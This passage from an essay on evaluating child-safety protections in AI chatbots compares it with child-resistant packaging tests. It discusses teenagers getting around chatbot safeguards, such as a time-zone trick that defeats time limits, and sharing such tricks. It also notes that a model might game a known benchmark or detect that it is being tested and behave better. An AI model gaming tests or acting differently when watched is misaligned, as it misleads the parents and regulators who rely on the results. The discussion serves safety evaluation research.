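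Murali and colleagues point out that simulated children avoid this problem. Adults can also help define failure without any child seeing the content. In *Understanding Parents' Desires in Moderating Children's Interactions with GenAI Chatbots*, Driscoll, Vucharatavintara and colleagues (2026) showed 24 parents 12 invented exchanges, with approval from an ethics board. In one, a child asks whether it is safe to climb on the roof to see the stars. Parents objected to things that a search for banned content would miss, such as a chatbot never asking what a child really means. The researchers used single exchanges because parents took three to five times as long to check longer ones, so this method suits short examples better than 20-turn conversations.

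Real families could safely test the controls. For example, 100 parent-teenager pairs could each get two new accounts and a few minutes to link them, set a time limit and find out whether crisis alerts are on. The tester would check the settings instead of asking whether the task felt easy, and 90 percent of pairs would have to succeed for the product to pass. California will require companies to test their interfaces with parents and children, but it sets no minimum success rate.

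Testers could also check whether families understand the notices. After setting up the accounts, a parent could read five short descriptions of conversations and say which would trigger an alert. Teenagers could say what they think the chatbot remembers and who can read their messages. Neither test would expose teenagers to harmful output.

The closest equivalent to the child panel would be a test of time limits. Teenagers would have ten minutes to get around a limit already in force on a test account, using a chatbot that discussed only a harmless subject. They could search online and help each other, as they would at home. The regulator could set a maximum share who may succeed, as it does for caps. The test would have caught the time-zone trick that defeats ChatGPT's Quiet Hours, if any of the teenagers knew it. The drawback is that some would learn a new trick, much as ISO worried that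 packaging panels train children to open dangerous packages.

### Frequent updates

A full assessment by the Institute can take weeks, according to Torney, so a chatbot may change before the results are published. A regulator also cannot assume that a newer model is at least as safe as an older one. Herlin reports in *We Tested 32 AI Models for Child Safety and the Results are Concerning* that GPT-5.4 scored lower on KORA's benchmark than GPT-5.2, and that Google's Gemini 3 models scored lower than Gemini 2.5 Flash.

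A company could run an automated test before every update and have people repeat the full test a few times a year. At 20 minutes each, the full test's 775 conversations would take about 260 hours, or less than a week for ten testers, plus time for review. The automated test is weaker because it would usually cover only the model and not the rest of the product, so a change to the age check or the alert system could go unnoticed for months.

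### Training to a known test

A manufacturer can design a cap specifically to pass the child panel without doing harm, because a cap that stops the panel will stop most other small children too. A chatbot, however, might learn to pass a test without becoming much safer. Herlin found that models that more often suggested a parent, teacher or other trusted adult tended to score higher on KORA's benchmark. A company could try to raise its score by adding that suggestion to every reply, but sometimes it is the wrong advice. Arif and colleagues examined 65 replies about situations in which a parent or relative might be causing the harm, and found that about a quarter recommended a parent or family member without qualification.

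They also trained their own model using feedback from their benchmark's judge, and acknowledge that the model's higher scores may partly reflect the judge's preferences. Human raters still chose the model's answers over a strong rival's in 53 to 56 of 90 cases, so at least some of the improvement was probably real.

Old tests can also become too easy. Stamatis and colleagues found that Ash and six general models all scored close to 100 percent on two published safety tests. On another test, 6.2 percent of Ash's replies were potentially harmful, compared with 18 to 52 percent for the other models.

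The usual remedy is to keep some prompts secret, as Krishna-Kumar and colleagues plan to do in future evaluations. But a company can see the prompts once testers send them to its servers, and outsiders cannot easily check whether a secret test is fair. Replacing the prompts regularly would help with the first problem but make results from different years harder to compare.

A model might also detect that it is being tested and behave better than usual. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that observing no failures does not establish reliability, and says readers should consider its findings on this kind of awareness. Long, ordinary-looking conversations on normal accounts would be harder to detect as tests than a list of crisis prompts, but would cost more.

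### Teenagers who plan and share

A teenager who finds a way around a chatbot's safeguards can post instructions online, unlike a three-year-old who works out how to open a cap. If only one teenager in 1,000 would discover a particular trick alone, a school of 1,000 students would have a 63 percent chance of including at least one who found it, and many others might soon know it. A test in which each simulated teenager starts from scratch would greatly underestimate how many could use the trick.

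Testers could collect tricks for getting past the safeguards from public forums and add them to the test every month, and companies could pay people who report new ones. The test would always lag behind the tricks shared in private group chats, and publishing the failures would show people which tricks work. Regulators could delay publication until the company had fixed the problem, but until then parents would be relying on a safeguard that the regulator knew was broken.

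### No earlier record of harm

Chatbots have no equivalent of the poisoning records that predated the packaging rules, so nobody can check whether products that pass a test cause less harm. *Child Safety in Generative AI* (Kong, 2026) proposes an evaluation framework based partly on reported incidents, which is a sensible way to choose what to test. But incident reports cannot show how often harm occurs, because nobody knows how many similar conversations went unreported.

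Companies could let outside clinicians review random samples of real conversations, as in the study of Ash, or share anonymised data, as Herlin asks. Outsiders could then learn how often safeguards fail in normal use, including the missed alerts that Torney and Radesky say they cannot yet count. This would risk teenagers' privacy, since a conversation can identify its author even without a name. The conversations also would not show what happened to the teenager afterwards.

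A company could create a comparison group by introducing a new default to randomly chosen accounts a few months before the rest. Comparing the two groups would give stronger evidence than Scherz had in Tacoma, where customers chose their own boxes. But if 1 in 10,000 teenagers would otherwise go to hospital for self-harm during the trial, and the default prevented a fifth of those cases, each group would need about 3.5 million teenagers for an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect. The largest companies have enough users, but researchers would have to link their accounts to hospital records, and half of the teenagers would have to wait for a protection that might have helped them.
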